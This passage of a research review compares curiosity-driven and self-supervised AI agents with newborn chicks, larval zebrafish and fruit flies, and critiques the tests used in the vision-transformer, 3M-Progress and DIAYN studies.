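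### Learning from a chick's viewpoint

A different network did much better with images from the same kind of chamber. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. A simulated chick collected 80,000 images in each of four versions of the chamber. The researchers roughly estimate that a real chick's brain learns from 430,000 images in its first day.

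The main loss was contrastive, like the one Du and colleagues used, but it matched each frame with the next two frames instead of matching two altered versions of one image. This trains the encoder to give similar vectors to views less than about a third of a second apart, which show the object from different angles as it rocks.

Pandey and colleagues then froze the transformers and trained a linear classifier to tell the two objects apart. When they trained the classifier on labelled images from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, all the transformers recognised the objects in the twelfth at least as well as the chicks did, although the smallest transformer did worse than the others. The transformers still matched the chicks when the labelled images came from only one range. A convolutional network trained with the same kind of loss did slightly better than the transformers.

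### Is the problem vision, exploration or the test?

The transformers' success does not explain why the curious agents failed, because the two experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Curious agents | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| What chose the views | A policy trained on intrinsic reward | A script |
| Encoder | Two convolutional layers | One to nine transformer layers |
| What trained the encoder | The policy's loss, based on intrinsic reward | Matching frames close together in time |
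| Test of recognition | Time spent beside the object | A classifier trained on labelled images |

Pak and colleagues suspect that the problem lay in the agents' memory, decision making or action rather than their visual encoder, because similar networks had learned to recognise the objects in earlier work. But one of the studies they cite, *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Pak and Wood, 2021), trained an 18-layer network on both objects from all 12 ranges of views. Its success is weak evidence about a two-layer encoder that has seen one object from one range. The training loss may also matter. In the scanned houses, the curious policy's own trained encoder recognised scenes less well than an untrained one.

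Exploration is another possible cause. The scripted chick kept the object in the centre of its view as it walked, then stopped and turned its head in random directions for 9.5 seconds. This gave the transformer many views of the object without it having to find them. A curious agent has to find the object, and its reward for watching falls as the rocking becomes predictable. *Neurobehavior of Exploring AI Agents* (2023) found that the curious agent Plan2Explore explored a labyrinth far less efficiently than mice.

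The test also favours chicks because imprinting draws them to familiar things, while curiosity draws agents to unfamiliar ones. The agents' weights were frozen, so the test measured habits the policy had formed while the object was still rewarding. An agent could encode the object equally well from every angle but have no reason to stand beside it. Since 63% of the agents did not reliably prefer their object even to a blank screen, their poor recognition scores are weak evidence about what they could see.

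The transformers had an easier test than the chicks, because the classifier received labelled examples of both objects and a chick gets no labels. Pandey and colleagues also tried a test closer to the chick's situation. They attached a decoder to the frozen transformer and trained it to reconstruct only images from the rearing chamber. They counted whichever test object was reconstructed with less error as the model's choice. This choice was correct 62.1% of the time, significantly better than guessing, but the drop from the classifier's score shows how much the labels had helped.

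Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Training the labelled classifier on the curious agents' frozen encoders would show whether the agents had learned features that were not evident in their behaviour. Training the transformer on images that the curious agents collected would show whether those images were good enough. If the transformer succeeded on those images but the agents' encoders failed the classifier test, the problem would be how the agents learned visual features.

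### Zebrafish that stop swimming

Other studies test which intrinsic reward makes an agent behave most like an animal, and whether the agent's internal activity then resembles the animal's brain activity. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of larval zebrafish whose heads were held still above a moving striped pattern. Normally, swimming changes how the stripes move past the fish. When the experimenters removed this effect, the fish swam for a while, gave up, and later tried again.

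The researchers trained a simulated fish with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, random network distillation, disagreement, and progress against a slowly moving average. These agents eventually settled into either constant swimming or constant rest. A new reward, 3M-Progress, produced repeated switching. It uses two forward models:

1. The old model learns how swimming normally moves the fish, and the researchers then freeze it.
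2. The new model learns what happens when the head is held still.
3. The mismatch ε is the squared difference between their predictions.
4. The reward is |ε̂ − ε|, where ε̂ is a running average of the mismatch.

Suppose ε is 1 when the fish swims, because only the old model predicts movement, and 0 when it rests. A fish that starts swimming after a long rest gets a reward of 1. Once the average has risen to 0.9, swimming earns only 0.1 but stopping earns 0.9, so the fish can keep earning reward by alternating. Oudeyer and colleagues had divided their robot's experience into regions to remove a similar incentive to switch between activities. Here, the reward builds in the switching that needs to be explained.

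Keller and colleagues compared behaviour by correlating the agent's swimming effort with the fish's around each switch. For brain activity, they matched each recorded cell to the single unit in the agent's network that correlated with it most. They set the ceiling for this comparison at how well one fish's activity predicted another's, which was nearly perfect. The 3M-Progress agent came close to that ceiling and had the best behavioural score, although the researchers did not train it on recordings from fish.

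The design of the reward makes the neural match less surprising. In the real fish, some neurons signal that swimming has failed, and support cells called astrocytes accumulate the signal until the fish stops. The mismatch and its running average play the same roles in the reward, so an agent that learns to predict the reward needs units that track them. The result supports this account of the circuit more than it supports curiosity in general. The old model also came from an agent trained with extrinsic reward to swim to a target and rest there. The competing curiosity methods had no such model, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of prior experience from the benefit of the new reward.

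*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)* (Hadi, 2026), an account of a talk on this work, reports that the Intrinsic Curiosity Module predicted about 60% of the variance in brain activity even though its agent never switched as the fish did. An agent can predict brain activity well while computing something quite different, because nearly all the variation in the fish's brain activity during this behaviour lies along two directions.

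### Fruit flies about to turn

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, October 2026) made a broader comparison, with 20 intrinsic rewards and a simulated fruit fly. The biological data came from nine flies walking on a floating ball in the dark. Activity in one region of their brains weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

Every tenth of a second, the simulated fly chose one of seven ready-made movements, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. Kutscher and colleagues trained one agent per reward in an arena with obstacles and smells, then froze it and tested it on a simulated ball. A simple classifier tried to predict the direction of each turn, first from the agent's internal activity and then from its recent speed and rotation alone. Chance is 50%. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation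 of the turning bias, the logarithm of right turns divided by left turns, across flies or runs:

| | From internal activity | From movement | Turning bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 0.17 ± 1.90 |
| DIAYN (skill discovery) | 82.1% | 74.7% | −0.37 ± 2.27 |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% | 0.38 ± 1.46 |
| Progress against a moving average | 60.3% | 72.4% | −3.78 ± 0.96 |

Nine of the 20 agents never turned or turned in only one direction. The agent with random network distillation never turned, and the one with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module made 14,997 right turns and no left ones.

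Kutscher and colleagues consider DIAYN, a competence method trained here with 50 skills, the best match for the flies. Its skills varied in turning bias about as much as the flies did, and its two prediction scores had the same ratio as theirs, about 1.1. But both scores were well above the flies', and Never Give Up came closer to the flies' 66.5%.

DIAYN's high score may also have little to do with preparing particular turns. Each half-hour run used a single skill, which the network received as an input. If one skill mostly turns left and another mostly turns right, a classifier can do well by recognising the skill. The flies also had strong individual biases. Always guessing each fly's more common direction would score about 61% on their turns, without any information about the moment before a turn. Kutscher and colleagues mixed turns from all flies or runs when splitting the data into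 training and test sets, so their method does not rule out this shortcut. Testing the classifier on a fly or skill excluded from training would rule it out.

A further control supports the same conclusion, because the raw signals from the simulated fly's joints and body predicted DIAYN's turns with 79.1% accuracy and the network's internal activity added only 3 percentage points. The researchers also did only one training run per reward, so the ranking could change if they repeated the experiment.

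The fish and fly studies do not identify one intrinsic reward that animals share. The fish study did not test skill discovery, and the fly study did not test 3M-Progress. A reward that makes an agent resemble an animal also does not necessarily help it learn a useful world model, since competence rewards did worst in the earlier comparison of 24 rewards.

### The same behaviour from different ways of learning

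An agent can predict an animal's behaviour even if the two learned to see in different ways. Lee and colleagues used features from several networks to predict how well chicks would recognise their object from each view. Features learned without labels predicted the chicks' choices about as well as features learned from labelled objects. Chicks never receive labels, so a network evidently does not have to learn as a chick does to predict its behaviour well. The prediction models could also weight each feature to fit the chicks' behaviour, which can hide differences between the networks.

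The fish and fly studies provide even less evidence about visual learning. Kutscher and colleagues set the simulated fly's visual input to zero during the test, to match the darkness of the original experiment. The zebrafish saw little besides moving stripes. Both studies compared fully trained agents with animals whose brains were already shaped by evolution and development, and neither tracked how visual features formed.

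Changing what an animal sees while it grows up would be a stronger test. Pandey and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which chicks needed to see smoothly moving objects to develop recognition across views. Researchers could show chicks and agents the same images of an object in scrambled order. An encoder that learns by matching successive frames should do much worse, while one that matches two altered copies of a single image should be almost unaffected. If the chicks' recognition suffered like only one of the encoders', that would be evidence about how chicks learn to see, which a match in final behaviour cannot provide.
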